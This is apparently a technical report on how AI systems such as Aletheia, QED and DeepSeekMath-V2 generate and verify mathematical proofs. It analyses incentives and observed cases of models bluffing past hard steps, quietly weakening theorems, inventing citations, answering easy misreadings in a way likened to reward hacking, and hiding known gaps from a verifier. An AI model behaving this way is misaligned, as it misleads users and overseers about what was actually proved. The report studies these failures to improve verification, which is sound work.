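Suppose the model must decide whether a statement can be derived from given premises, and that it can't. The model could bluff by answering that it can, which earns a reward *b* every time. Or it could try to refute the statement, which earns *r* if it succeeds, with probability *p*, and nothing otherwise. In a common training method, the model answers the same question *n* times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. If *k* of the answers are bluffs, the average reward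 is (*kb* + (*n* − *k*)*pr*)/*n*. A bluff therefore beats the average by

(*n* − *k*)/*n* × (*b* − *pr*)

This is positive when *b* is greater than *pr*. Suppose a bluff earns 0.3 and a refutation earns 1, but the model succeeds in only 10% of its attempts to refute. An honest attempt earns 0.1 on average, so training pushes the model towards bluffing. At a success rate of 50%, an honest attempt earns 0.5 on average, so training pushes the model towards honest attempts. The same comparison gives the confidence threshold for abstaining under a penalty.

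For proofs in prose, *b* would be the average reward a grader gives to a confident proof with a hole in it. Harder problems have a lower *p*, so the incentive is greatest on research problems.

An and colleagues saw behaviour that looks like bluffing. The models often identified the hard step, then wrote "clearly" or "it is straightforward to verify" instead of proving it, while proving routine facts at length. Some altered a quantifier, added an assumption or proved only a special case, and presented the result as the original theorem. This does not prove that training is the cause, because a model that couldn't do the hard step and didn't detect its failure might write much the same thing.

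Aletheia's success doesn't show which of its developers' two hypotheses is right either, because its design removes the earlier thinking and gives the model a new task at the same time. The developers acknowledge this, and they make checking a separate step because that works in practice.

### Setting up a second look

A fresh context and a different model are easy to combine:

1. Keep only the problem statement and the finished proof. Leave out the thinking, the failed attempts and any earlier verdict.
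2. Open a new session, preferably with a model from another developer, and put both texts in the user's message.
3. Ask the model to find errors and gaps, not to say whether the proof is correct.
4. Compare the statement that the proof establishes with the original problem, word by word.

Leaving out earlier verdicts matters because a reviewer who sees one may just agree with it. Song describes a pilot with several stages of review, where later reviewers could see the earlier conclusions and only confirmed them.

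QED follows a similar procedure with more structure. Its verifier sees only the problem and the proof. Up to three models can write proofs in parallel, with up to three verifiers for each. An and colleagues had found that a single verifier told to check everything spread its attention too thinly and missed critical errors, so they split the work into two stages. The first checks the problem statement, completeness, citations and how the proof divides into subgoals. The second, which runs only if all of these pass, checks the mathematics line by line.

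The citation check opens each source and looks for the exact theorem. Without it, a high percentage of citations in research-level proofs from strong models such as GPT-5.5 had errors, such as a theorem that was not in the source.

QED also makes the prover mark every nontrivial original step and write it out in full, with no "clearly" or "obviously" in those steps. An and colleagues removed this rule on two probability problems that needed both a lower and an upper bound. The prover then worked out the easier lower bound but only sketched the upper bound.

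Experts confirmed QED's solutions to five of 18 research projects. In the runs where GPT-5.5 acted as both prover and verifier, the verifier passed 17 of 214 candidates, and experts accepted all 17. This is good evidence that a model can usefully check its own proofs when the procedure is strict enough. An and colleagues call this result a false positive rate of zero, but in this report's terms it is a precision of 100%. With only 17 proofs, the true precision could be as low as about 84%, or lower if several proofs concern the same project and are therefore likely to be right or wrong together.

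### Writing out every step

Forced elaboration goes further. Instead of asking the verifier to find an error, the developer asks it to expand each step into a detailed derivation, and treats failure to do so as a warning. The step-by-step verifier that Sun ran on Aletheia's answers to problem 7 works this way. It goes through the following procedure:

1. Split the proof into single deductions and mark each one "open".
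2. For each deduction, list what it takes from earlier in the proof, what it takes from outside, and which routine rules it uses.
3. Give a proof or a precise source for every outside statement, and explain why it applies.
4. Derive the conclusion from the lists by the same route as the original. If this works, mark the step "verified". Replacing the argument with a better one is not allowed.
5. Mark a step "flawed" only after naming a specific false statement or invalid inference. Then investigate the objection again, and reopen the step if the objection is only about wording or convention.
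6. Accept the proof when every step is verified. Reject it if a flaw survives the second look, or if five attempts in a row make no progress.

To pass Aletheia A's false line, χ(X) = 2χ(Y), the verifier would have to write down the general rule behind it as an outside statement and support that rule. No source can support the rule, because it is false. The ban on replacement arguments also stops the verifier from quietly repairing the proof, which is one of the failures that Naik and colleagues found.

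Sun tested the procedure on 21 proofs from the First Proof problems, 11 correct and 10 wrong, and compared it with three simpler checks. All four used versions of GPT-5.4. A rejection counted only if the verifier found a real error. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Check | Correct proofs passed, of 11 | Wrong proofs rejected, of 10 | Right verdicts, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, one prompt | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
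| Whole proof, strict prompt in the Codex agent | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| One sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Every step written out with sources | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The whole improvement in the total came from reading one sentence at a time. Writing out the steps with their sources caught one more wrong proof, Aletheia A's, but also rejected one more correct proof. That is a good trade when most candidates are wrong, as on research problems, though a difference of one proof could be luck. Even a checker that rejects all ten wrong proofs in a test could still accept about 25% of wrong proofs in general.

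Sun then ran the verifier ten more times on Aletheia A's main argument, with the missing assumption about matrices added. It rejected the argument nine times and passed the false line once, without examining it carefully. Some of the rejections gave a poor reason. They objected that the line contradicted something established earlier, but the argument is a proof by contradiction, so it is supposed to reach a contradiction.

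The verifier passed Aletheia B's correct proof only after Sun supplied both the field's unstated convention and a sketch of a reference solution, so the result doesn't show whether the convention alone would have been enough. During that run the verifier raised two false alarms, one of them because a source on the web gave a series expansion in a different form. It withdrew that objection on the second look, since a different formula elsewhere does not make this one wrong.

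Other work helps explain which errors elaboration exposes. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, rewrite a solution as a series of states, each listing what the solution has established so far. Every change between states needs a citation, a computation or a fact from the problem, so a hidden assumption shows up as a change without a justification. They planted errors in 95 proofs and compared this method with judging the proof as a whole. Their method caught 90.6% of hidden assumptions, compared with 62.5% for whole-proof judging, and all the invented citations, compared with 90%. It did no better on arithmetic mistakes or misapplied theorems, which are just as visible in ordinary prose. Because the errors were planted, these rates may not hold for a generator's own mistakes.

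*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) also divides a proof into parts, each with its own premises and conclusion in ordinary language. The verifier checks one part at a time, assuming the earlier ones are correct. On every benchmark in the study, this method did better than checking the original text.

### What the extra checks cost

All these methods use more computing power. Each of QED's five successful projects cost between about $50 and $1,000, including the search for the proof. Sun's verifier writes far more text than the proof contains, and may return to the same step several times.

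Strict checks also reject correct proofs that are merely terse. Two of the three correct proofs that Sun's verifier rejected were answers to problem 10. The problem describes a matrix as positive semidefinite, which allows zeros on its diagonal, but the proofs divide by the diagonal entries. Specialists assume that matrices of this kind have positive diagonals, so they saw no gap.

Step-by-step checking can also miss how a proof fits together. When Naik and colleagues instructed GPT-5.2 to check proofs this way, its balanced accuracy fell by 27.3% because it rejected too many correct proofs. They suggest that a verifier working step by step may overlook a part of the proof that resolves an apparent inconsistency elsewhere. Checks that use a proof assistant can also reject correct proofs. In *LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates people's written proofs into Lean marked 11 of 56 fully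 correct proofs as wrong and another four as incomplete.

Saldivar and Slivinski try to recover some of these proofs with a filter for pedantic objections. The judge must list each objection separately, and the filter overrules a rejection only if all the objections are pedantic. Even so, their system certified only 105 of 185 expert-level answers, and 91.4% of those 105 were correct.

A false rejection matters more on a hard problem, where the discarded proof may have been the only correct one among hundreds of candidates. On an easy problem, the generator can write another correct proof, so the developer only has to run an extra attempt. An and colleagues report expert reviews of the 17 proofs that QED's verifier passed, but not of the 197 it rejected, so nobody knows how many of the rejected proofs were correct.

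## A loop that writes, checks and revises proofs

Google DeepMind's Aletheia checks its proofs in a separate step, which it repeats until a proof passes or it gives up. The company has reported results on olympiad problems, doctoral exercises, research lemmas and open conjectures. Nearly every olympiad proof that Aletheia released was correct. On the open conjectures, only 6.5% of the answers that experts could grade correctly solved the intended problem.

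### Three parts and a stopping rule

Feng and colleagues built Aletheia from a generator, a verifier and a reviser. Each makes its own series of calls to a Gemini model, and all three work in ordinary mathematical prose. The loop runs as follows:

1. The generator writes a candidate solution.
2. The verifier reads the candidate and judges it.
3. If the verifier finds a critical flaw, the generator starts the problem again. If the flaws are smaller, the reviser corrects the candidate and returns it to the verifier.
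4. The loop ends when the verifier approves a candidate, or when the attempts reach a limit that the developers set in advance. At the limit, Aletheia reports no solution.

*Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* describes the limit as a set number of model calls. Raising it can increase coverage, because the generator has more chances to find a correct proof, but it can also lower precision, because the verifier has more chances to pass a wrong one. Suppose the generator cannot solve a problem and the verifier passes 5% of wrong proofs. The chance of releasing a wrong proof is 5% after one attempt and 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, after 20 independent attempts, because only one has to pass.

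Real attempts are not independent, and a verifier may catch a certain mistake every time. A reviser given the verifier's objection may correct the proof, or may only reword it so that the verifier no longer flags the mistake. A developer therefore needs to measure the false acceptance rate of the whole loop, which can be much higher than that of a single check.

Problem 7 of First Proof took about ten times as much computing power as any problem Feng and colleagues had tried before. They explain that the generator needed much more computation to produce a candidate proof, and that it took more rounds to pass the verifier. One of the two agents still ended with a critically flawed proof.

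### Searching the literature

Research proofs rely on published theorems, and a model that works from memory often invents them. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a model without internet access had to determine whether a certain knot has infinite order in a group that topologists use to classify knots. It cited Theorem 3.1 of a nonexistent 2013 article, giving two authors, a journal, a volume and page numbers.

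The model invented far fewer titles and authors once its developers had trained it extensively to use Google Search and read web pages. Internet access alone had not been enough. The remaining errors were subtler. In one answer, the model cited a real 1976 paper by Galambos for a "classical result" that the paper does not contain, namely that for almost all whole numbers, each prime factor beyond a fixed point exceeds the product of all the smaller ones.

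Letting the model search reduced the number of false citations but made those that remained harder to spot. A reader can expose an invented article with a quick search, but has to open a real article and look for the theorem to see that the model has misquoted it. Letting the model run Python code helped only slightly with calculation errors, perhaps because Gemini already made few of them.

### Scores on olympiad problems and doctoral exercises

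IMO-ProofBench Advanced is a set of 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Aletheia answered 29 of them without internet access, and human experts graded the proofs. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Feng and colleagues report scores of 95.1% overall and 98.3% on the answered problems. In the March version, they caution that Aletheia is still more prone to errors than human experts, even with its verifier.

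These two scores are average marks, which are slightly different from precision. With 29 proofs, the score would be 100% if all were correct and 96.6% if one failed completely, so 98.3% is possible only if the graders gave partial credit. A proof with a small gap lowers the average slightly, whereas a strict count would treat it as wrong.

The other test, FutureMath Basic, is an internal set of doctoral-level exercises. Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of them and got more than 82% of those right. If these limits were the exact values, it would answer 60 of every 100 problems, 49 correctly and 11 wrongly. With 1 point for each correct answer and a penalty of 1 for each wrong one, it would score 38. With a penalty of 9, it would score about −50, which is worse than the 0 it would get for releasing no answers.

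Aletheia outscored Gemini Deep Think on both tests at every level of computing power the team tested. Deep Think uses the same underlying model without Aletheia's loop. The margin on olympiad problems is small, since Google DeepMind (2026) reports that Deep Think's best score there is about 90%. Aletheia reached its score with less computing power.

### The first batch of First Proof

The organisers of First Proof released their ten problems on 5 February 2026 and kept the answers encrypted until the end of 13 February. Most of the problems were lemmas, intermediate results proved on the way to a larger theorem. Problem 7 was harder, and Weinberger had listed it as an open problem in a 2023 book. *First Proof Second Batch* describes the first round as an informal experiment in which the organisers enforced no rules and graded no solutions.

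Google DeepMind therefore had to arrange its own grading. Feng and colleagues asked at least two academic mathematicians about each problem, some of whom were partly affiliated with Google. They counted a proof as correct if it was "publishable after minor revisions". Aletheia received the problems exactly as the organisers had written them, and nobody helped it or edited its answers. The team emailed the solutions to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline.

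Before anyone saw an answer, it went through the final review, with Gemini 3 Deep Think as the reviewer. The reviewer had to work out for itself how to approach the problem, then check the solution line by line for fallacies, unstated assumptions and calculation errors. It then had to give one of three verdicts:

- **CORRECT** means that the solution is flawless and completely rigorous and needs no changes. The reviewer formats it as a paper.
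- **FIXABLE** means that the main approach is sound but the solution has minor errors, missing steps or too little rigour. The reviewer writes a complete corrected version.
- **WRONG** means that the solution is fundamentally flawed and would need a new approach. The reviewer explains the flaw, and the system withholds the solution.

The table shows the experts' final judgement of each answer, with the reviewer's verdict in brackets.

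| Problem | Aletheia A | Aletheia B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No output | No output |
| 2 | Correct (CORRECT) | Correct (CORRECT) |
| 3 | No output | No output (WRONG) |
| 4 | No output | No output |
| 5 | Correct (FIXABLE) | Misread the question (CORRECT) |
| 6 | No output | No output |
| 7 | Critically flawed (FIXABLE) | Correct (CORRECT) |
| 8 | Inadequate (CORRECT) | Disputed: 5 of 7 experts said correct (CORRECT) |
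| 9 | Correct (CORRECT) | Correct (CORRECT) |
| 10 | Correct (CORRECT) | Correct (CORRECT) |

One of Aletheia B's six answers failed. Its precision was 83% if its answer to problem 8 counts as correct and 67%, the same as Aletheia A's, if it does not.

The experts disagreed about problem 8 but mostly agreed about its mathematics. None found an outright error, but most thought parts of the argument were vague. The weakest step joined smooth pieces of a surface along its edges. Five experts thought an ordinary revision could supply the missing details, and two thought the proof was incomplete without them.

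### What the final review caught

The reviewer checked 13 solutions that Aletheia's own loop had produced and removed one, Aletheia B's attempt at problem 3. Feng and colleagues do not report an expert's opinion of that solution, so it is unclear whether the removal was correct. The reviewer let through all three solutions that the experts later rejected.

It gave its highest verdict to two of these, Aletheia A's answer to problem 8 and Aletheia B's answer to problem 5. It gave the same verdict to Aletheia B's disputed proof, which most experts would not have published without revision. Its instructions also required every citation to include a precise statement number, but it missed that Aletheia A's answer to problem 2 cited two papers without any. The mathematicians found nothing else wrong with that answer.

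One likely reason is that Aletheia A uses the same underlying model as the reviewer, so the two would share blind spots.

The FIXABLE verdict creates a further risk because the model that decides a proof is repairable also writes the repair. In the pipeline Feng and colleagues describe, the rewritten proof goes straight to the output. The reviewer rewrote Aletheia A's answer to problem 7, and the system released it with the false claim about Euler characteristics still in it. The rewritten answer to problem 5 was correct.

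A developer could return each rewritten proof to the verifier, or withhold everything marked FIXABLE. Withholding would have left Aletheia A with four answers, three of them correct. Its precision would have risen from 67% to 75%, but its coverage would have fallen from 60% to 40%. This is a poor tradeoff because the rule would have discarded a correct answer to remove a single wrong one.

### Six solved problems, but not six out of six

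Google DeepMind's main result is that Aletheia solved six of the ten problems. It counts a problem as solved if either agent's answer was correct, with problem 8 decided by majority. This "best of two" count fairly measures what the agents could find between them, but the filter's precision was at most 75%, since the experts accepted no more than nine of the twelve answers the agents released.

Someone who received all twelve answers would have to choose between two for each of the six problems. Both answers were acceptable for problems 2, 9 and 10, but only one was acceptable for problems 5, 7 and 8, so choosing by coin toss would give 4.5 correct answers on average. The reviewer's verdicts would not have helped. Preferring answers marked CORRECT to those marked FIXABLE gives the right answer to problem 7 but the wrong one to problem 5, and the two answers to problem 8 got the same verdict,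 so the average is still 4.5.

The team made the choice itself and, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, drew on its own expertise to do so. Choosing quickly was hard even for experts. Before the deadline, three experts had accepted Aletheia A's answer to problem 8, but a closer reading showed that it was inadequate. The team had also guessed that Aletheia B's answer to problem 7 was incorrect, because it arrived late and few people at the company knew the subject. That answer was correct, and the team later wrote it up as a separate paper because its argument differs from Weinberger's.

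The problems without an answer are also hard to interpret. Between them, the two agents gave no answer eight times, once because of the final review. In the other seven cases, Aletheia either reported that it had found no solution or ran out of time, and Feng and colleagues do not separate the two. An agent that runs out of time has not judged its proof to be wrong, and might have released a wrong one with more time.

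It is also unknown how many correct proofs Aletheia discarded. AI could solve at least two of the four unanswered problems at the time, since experts regard OpenAI's answers to problems 4 and 6 as correct. Aletheia may never have found a correct proof for either problem, or its verifier may have rejected one. Experts would have to grade the rejected candidates to find out.

### OpenAI's submissions

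OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the same problems and published an attempt at all ten just after the deadline. OpenAI initially thought six were likely to be correct. A week later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it withdrew its support for one of the six, the answer to problem 2, after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. It still thought the answers to problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 had a high chance of being correct, and several others were under review.

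Google DeepMind's Aletheia withheld answers automatically, whereas OpenAI released all its answers and its staff and advisers said which ones they believed. If the five remaining answers on OpenAI's first list are correct and the sixth is wrong, the list's precision was 83%. That figure measures how well the staff and advisers judged the proofs, not how well the model judged its own.

People also helped produce the proofs. OpenAI was still training the model that week, and staff sometimes suggested that a newer version retry a strategy that had looked promising in an earlier attempt. After experts commented on some of the proofs, staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them. They also passed text between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting, and chose the best of a few attempts for some problems.

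Such help can matter even if nobody supplies a mathematical idea, because a request to expand a particular step shows the model where an expert suspects a gap. Feng and colleagues make this point about research problems in general, where knowing which step to ask about takes expertise. OpenAI called its own process a "fast sprint" and conceded that a proper evaluation would need tighter controls.

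Both Aletheia agents solved problem 2. Aletheia A defined one function before considering any particular representation, as the problem requires. It then showed that if the function failed for any representation, a certain positive volume would have to be zero.

### Seven hundred open problems

Somebody already knew the answer to each of First Proof's problems. In December 2025, the team had tried an earlier version of Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems that Thomas Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia attempted all of them within a week, and *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

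| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| Aletheia attempted the problem | 700 |
| Aletheia returned an answer | 212 |
| The answer was too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
| The answer was wrong | 137 |
| The answer was technically right, but not to the question Erdős meant | 50 |
| The answer was right as intended | 13 |

Coverage was 30%. The mathematicians could grade 200 of the 212 answers, and 63 of those were technically correct, a precision of 31.5%. Only 13 correctly answered the intended question, which lowers precision to 6.5%. Someone reading all 212 answers would find one of these 13 for about every 16 read.

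The filter did save work, because the team could not have read answers to all 700 problems. But Aletheia produced neither a technically correct nor an ambiguous answer on 625 of them, and on 137 of those (22%) it returned a wrong answer. Because almost all the problems were beyond it, even this rate meant that wrong answers outnumbered right ones by more than two to one.

Most of the mathematicians who first graded the 212 answers were not specialists in the problems. They worked quickly to cut the list to 27 for the experts, and may have misjudged some answers. The specialists disagreed about the first answer to problem 1051, in which Aletheia justified an important step with "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences". Four of the five graders accepted this as standard, one considered it too loose, and they still disagreed after discussing it. The team used the answer from another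 run instead.

Aletheia's precision on First Proof was at least twice as high, but the difference between the two figures doesn't reflect the verifiers alone. The later agents had better underlying models and an improved loop. Their problems were also easier, so the base rate of correct proofs was probably higher.

### Why 63 correct answers became 13

The 50 answers in between were valid proofs, but they answered questions Erdős did not mean to ask, and the results were often trivial. Feng and colleagues found that most of these came from ambiguous terms or notation. For example, "convolution" can mean two ways of combining functions on the whole numbers. Bloom's website explains its conventions, but nobody had given Aletheia those explanations.

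Other questions were faulty as written. Some lost a condition when someone copied them to the website, and some were already wrong in Erdős's papers. The website copied problem 75 accurately from a 1995 paper, and Aletheia gave a correct and nontrivial solution. Outside experts then explained that Erdős had misstated the question in that paper.

Feng and colleagues also think the model contributes to the problem. They find that it tends to answer the easiest interpretation of an ambiguous question, even if no specialist would read the question that way. They compare this to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task its developers intended.

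The filter would favour misreadings even if the model didn't. Suppose the intended reading of a question is too hard for the generator, but an accidental reading is trivial. A good verifier will discard the generator's wrong proofs of the hard version and pass a correct proof of the trivial one. As the problems get harder, a larger share of the surviving proofs will be proofs of misreadings.

Better checking of a proof's steps cannot ensure that the proof answers the intended question. A verifier that never made a logical error could have discarded all 137 wrong answers and kept the 63 technically correct ones, but only 13 of those (21%) answered the intended question. The system also needs the conventions behind each problem, and the verifier has to check whether the theorem proved matches the question. When the question itself is faulty, a person who knows the field may have to notice that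 the answer was suspiciously easy.

Even the 13 were not all new. The experts sorted them as follows:

- For five problems, Aletheia found that the literature already contained a solution.
- For four, it produced its own solution, but people later found an earlier one. Problem 397 was nearly the same as a question from the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.
- For two, it solved one part of a problem with several parts.
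- For two, it gave what seems to be the first full solution.

The last two groups make up the four new results. The team thinks none of them is enough for a research paper, though mathematicians and AI later generalized the solution to problem 1051 together, which led to a paper. The count of new results was once nine, but it fell as the team and outside experts searched the literature. That search took longer than any other step, including checking the proofs.

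Feng and colleagues also gave the 13 problems to Gemini Deep Think, which solved eight while using about twice as much computing power per problem. This suggests the loop helps, but the comparison favours Aletheia because the team had chosen problems that Aletheia had already solved. A second run of Aletheia might also have missed some of them.

### Later results

Most of Aletheia's published results date from early 2026. *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* counts six papers, including two in which Aletheia did essentially all the mathematics. One of those two calculates constants called eigenweights, which arise in arithmetic geometry. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, a survey from November 2026, still uses these results and the Erdős study to describe Aletheia. Nature reports that Aletheia could not take part in First Proof's second batch because the organisers allowed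 only systems built on publicly available models.

Other systems have since replaced the prose verifier with a proof assistant. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) describes an agent that writes its proofs in Lean. It solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem. That is 2.5% of the problems attempted, compared with 0.6% for Aletheia's four new results, though the agent was newer and worked on a different set of problems.

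Google DeepMind's newest results come from Cogentic, an internal system in which several Gemini 4 agents work together. In December 2026, Cogentic proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a 1984 prediction about the average size of certain groups in number theory. The proof and a companion paper run to 261 pages (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*, 2026). DeepMind had not yet released the Lean code when it posted them (Radar Digital, *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*, 2026), so outside mathematicians had only the prose to check.

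## Training a model to grade its own proofs honestly

Aletheia's developers instruct an existing Gemini model to check proofs. A developer can also train a model to check better, using verdicts on proofs as rewards in reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of this approach. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released the model of the same name in November 2025. Its researchers first trained a verifier, then a generator that writes a proof and grades its own work. Part of the generator's reward depends on how accurate that grade is.

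### Training the verifier

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It lists the faults it finds and then gives one of three scores:

- **1** for a complete and rigorous proof with every step justified.
- **0.5** for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details.
- **0** for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap, or one that does not address the problem.

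To score 1, a proof that cites a published result must also prove that result. This rule suits olympiad problems, but most research proofs rely on published theorems without proving them, so they could not score 1.

For training data, the team collected 17,503 competition problems from the website Art of Problem Solving. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote candidate proofs, and mathematical experts scored a random sample. If the experts gave a proof the score *s* and the verifier gave it *s*′, the verifier's reward was

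1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

provided that its answer followed the required format. Otherwise the reward was zero.

A verifier can earn this reward in full by giving a wrong proof a score of 0, even if the error it reports does not exist. The generator later uses these reports to revise its proofs, so an invented error could lead it to rewrite a sound step and leave the false one unchanged.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, a second model that reviews the verifier's report. It checks whether the reported errors are real and whether they justify the score, then grades the report 0, 0.5 or 1. Experts had graded a set of reports in this way to provide its training data. With *M* as the meta-verifier's grade, the verifier's reward became

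format × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *M*

where "format" is 1 or 0. The average grade of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the meta-verifier that awarded these grades had also supplied part of the reward. *AdvancedMathBench* also rewards verifiers through a meta-verifier, which compares each report with an expert's.

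### Rewarding an accurate self-assessment

When Shao and colleagues asked a generator to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They changed this by rewarding both parts of the reply. The verifier scores the proof *s*, the generator scores its own proof *s*′, and the meta-verifier gives the self-assessment the grade *M*. The generator's reward is

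format × [0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *M*]

The weights are α = 0.76 for the proof and β = 0.24 for the self-assessment.

Suppose a generator trained this way writes Aletheia A's answer to problem 7, with its false line about Euler characteristics, and the verifier catches the error and scores the proof 0. If the generator also scores the proof 0 and correctly identifies the false line, its reward is 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 × 1 = 0.24. If it scores the proof 1, its reward is 0.

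The table gives the reward for other combinations. It assumes that *M* is 1 whenever the two scores agree.

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 to 0.50, depending on *M* |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

A correct proof with an accurate grade earns the highest reward, so the generator does best to fix any fault before it answers. It gains little by giving up and admitting failure, because a poor proof with an accurate grade earns only 0.24. A real attempt with a 10% chance of success, also graded accurately, earns about 0.32 on average (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.24).

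### When honesty stops paying

The formula rewards agreement with the verifier, which is the same as honesty only when the verifier is right. Three simple checkers passed the flawed answer to problem 7. If DeepSeek's verifier also passed it, a generator that scored itself 1 would get the full reward, while one that scored itself 0 and identified the false line would get 0.76. Even if the meta-verifier confirmed the error, the second generator's reward would stay at 0.76, because the mismatch between its score and the verifier's already sets the self-assessment term to zero.

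Let *q* be the probability that the verifier gives a proof 1 rather than 0. The generator's average reward is *q* if it gives its own proof 1, and 0.24 + 0.52*q* if it gives it 0. The two are equal at *q* = 50%. Below that, the generator gets a higher average reward by admitting the fault than by claiming success, and above it the reverse is true.

A penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer gives the same threshold. A self-score of 1 therefore means only that the proof will probably pass, far short of the 99% confidence a developer might want before releasing it.

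The reward also does not encourage the generator to disclose gaps in the proof itself. Suppose the generator has detected a gap in one step. If it discloses the gap in the proof and the verifier scores the proof 0, its reward is 0.24. If it makes the proof look complete and reports the gap only in the self-assessment, its expected reward is 0.24 + 0.52*q*, where *q* is the probability that the verifier misses the gap. The second reward is higher whenever *q* is above zero. A reader who sees only the proof would then not learn about the gap.

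DeepSeek started each round of generator training from the verifier it had just trained, so the two probably miss many of the same errors, which makes the problem worse. If both missed an error, both would grade the wrong proof as correct, and the generator would earn the full reward without deliberately overstating its grade.

### Labelling new proofs without people

As the generator improves, its errors become subtler, and the verifier needs new examples to learn from. Experts were slow to grade these, so Shao and colleagues automated the work:

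1. The verifier writes *n* independent reports on each proof.
2. For each report that finds a fault, the meta-verifier makes *m* assessments. The report counts as valid if a majority of them confirm it.
3. If at least *k* valid reports give the lowest score that any report gave, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no report contains a confirmed fault, the label is 1. In the remaining cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

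For example, suppose three of eight reports have a score of 0, and the meta-verifier confirms two of them. If *k* is 2, the label is 0. If *k* is 3, the proof goes to an expert or is dropped.

The method relies on two observations. Running a verifier many times makes it more likely to find a real fault, and confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. If the verifier has a 10% chance of finding a fault in each run, the chance that every run misses it is 43% with eight independent runs and about 0.1% with 64.

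A flawed proof gets the label 1 if the verifier never detects the flaw, however many reports it writes. The next round of training then teaches the verifier that the proof is correct. In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues found that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they give no figure.

### Proving well and judging well

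DeepSeekMath-V2's best-known results come from a large search. The model wrote 64 proofs for each problem and 64 reports on each proof. It then used the reports to revise the 64 highest-scoring proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Experts graded the highest-scoring proof for each problem.

| Test | Who graded the proofs | Result | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
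| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | Experts | 5 of 6 problems solved | Proving, with search |
| China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) 2024 | Experts | 4 of 6 solved, and part of another | Proving, with search |
| Putnam 2024 | Experts | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 | Proving, with search |
| 91 problems at the level of China's high-school league | DeepSeek's verifier | Better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | Proving without revision |
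| 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist | DeepSeek's verifier | The proofs the model rated highest scored above its average | Self-assessment |
| The verifier's reports | The meta-verifier | Average grade up from 0.85 to 0.96 | Whether reported errors are real |

The contest scores depend partly on good checking, since the search uses it to choose which proofs to revise. But they do not show how much of the performance came from checking and how much from writing many proofs.

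The shortlist experiment comes closest to testing self-assessment. For each problem, the model made 32 separate attempts, revising its proof up to seven times or until it gave itself full marks. The proof it scored highest was much better than the average of the 32, so the model could rank its own proofs. More rounds of revision also raised the average. However, the verifier that judged these proofs was the one whose scores the model had learned to predict, so the experiment would not have exposed an error that both miss.

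Shao and colleagues also report that the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs of problems it had not fully solved. They do not report how often the model gave full marks to a wrong proof, or how it performs without the self-assessment term in the reward. These results would most directly show whether the reward made the model more honest.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system, built at NVIDIA, that used DeepSeek's reward design but set α to 1 and β to 0, so the model was rewarded only for its proof and not for grading itself. With two other versions of the model and a separate panel of checks, the system scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 olympiad, one above the gold threshold. A strong prover therefore does not need a reward for grading itself, although this run cannot show whether the reward would have helped.

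### Learning to judge, or learning a style

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison by training three small Qwen2.5 models on math problems with final answers. One copy of each model learned to solve problems, and another learned only to judge whether its own solutions were right. Both were rewarded using an answer key, and the judging copy trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. A third copy alternated between the two tasks.

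The table gives average accuracy on six sets of problems, then accuracy at judging another model's solutions.

| Model size (parameters) | Solving: trained to solve | Solving: trained to judge | Solving: alternating | Judging: before training | Judging: trained to solve | Judging: trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
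| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training on judging made the models about as good at solving problems as training on solving did. The largest model also used only about a quarter as much text per problem when trained on judging. Training on solving did not reliably improve judging, and it made the 3-billion-parameter model worse at it. These results support DeepSeek's choice to train checking as a separate skill.

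The advantage of training a model to judge rather than to solve may not carry over to large models. On the judging test, it was 16 points for the smallest model but less than one point for the largest. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested larger models. Their rewards also came from an answer key, which a model cannot influence with a persuasive argument, and proofs have no such key.

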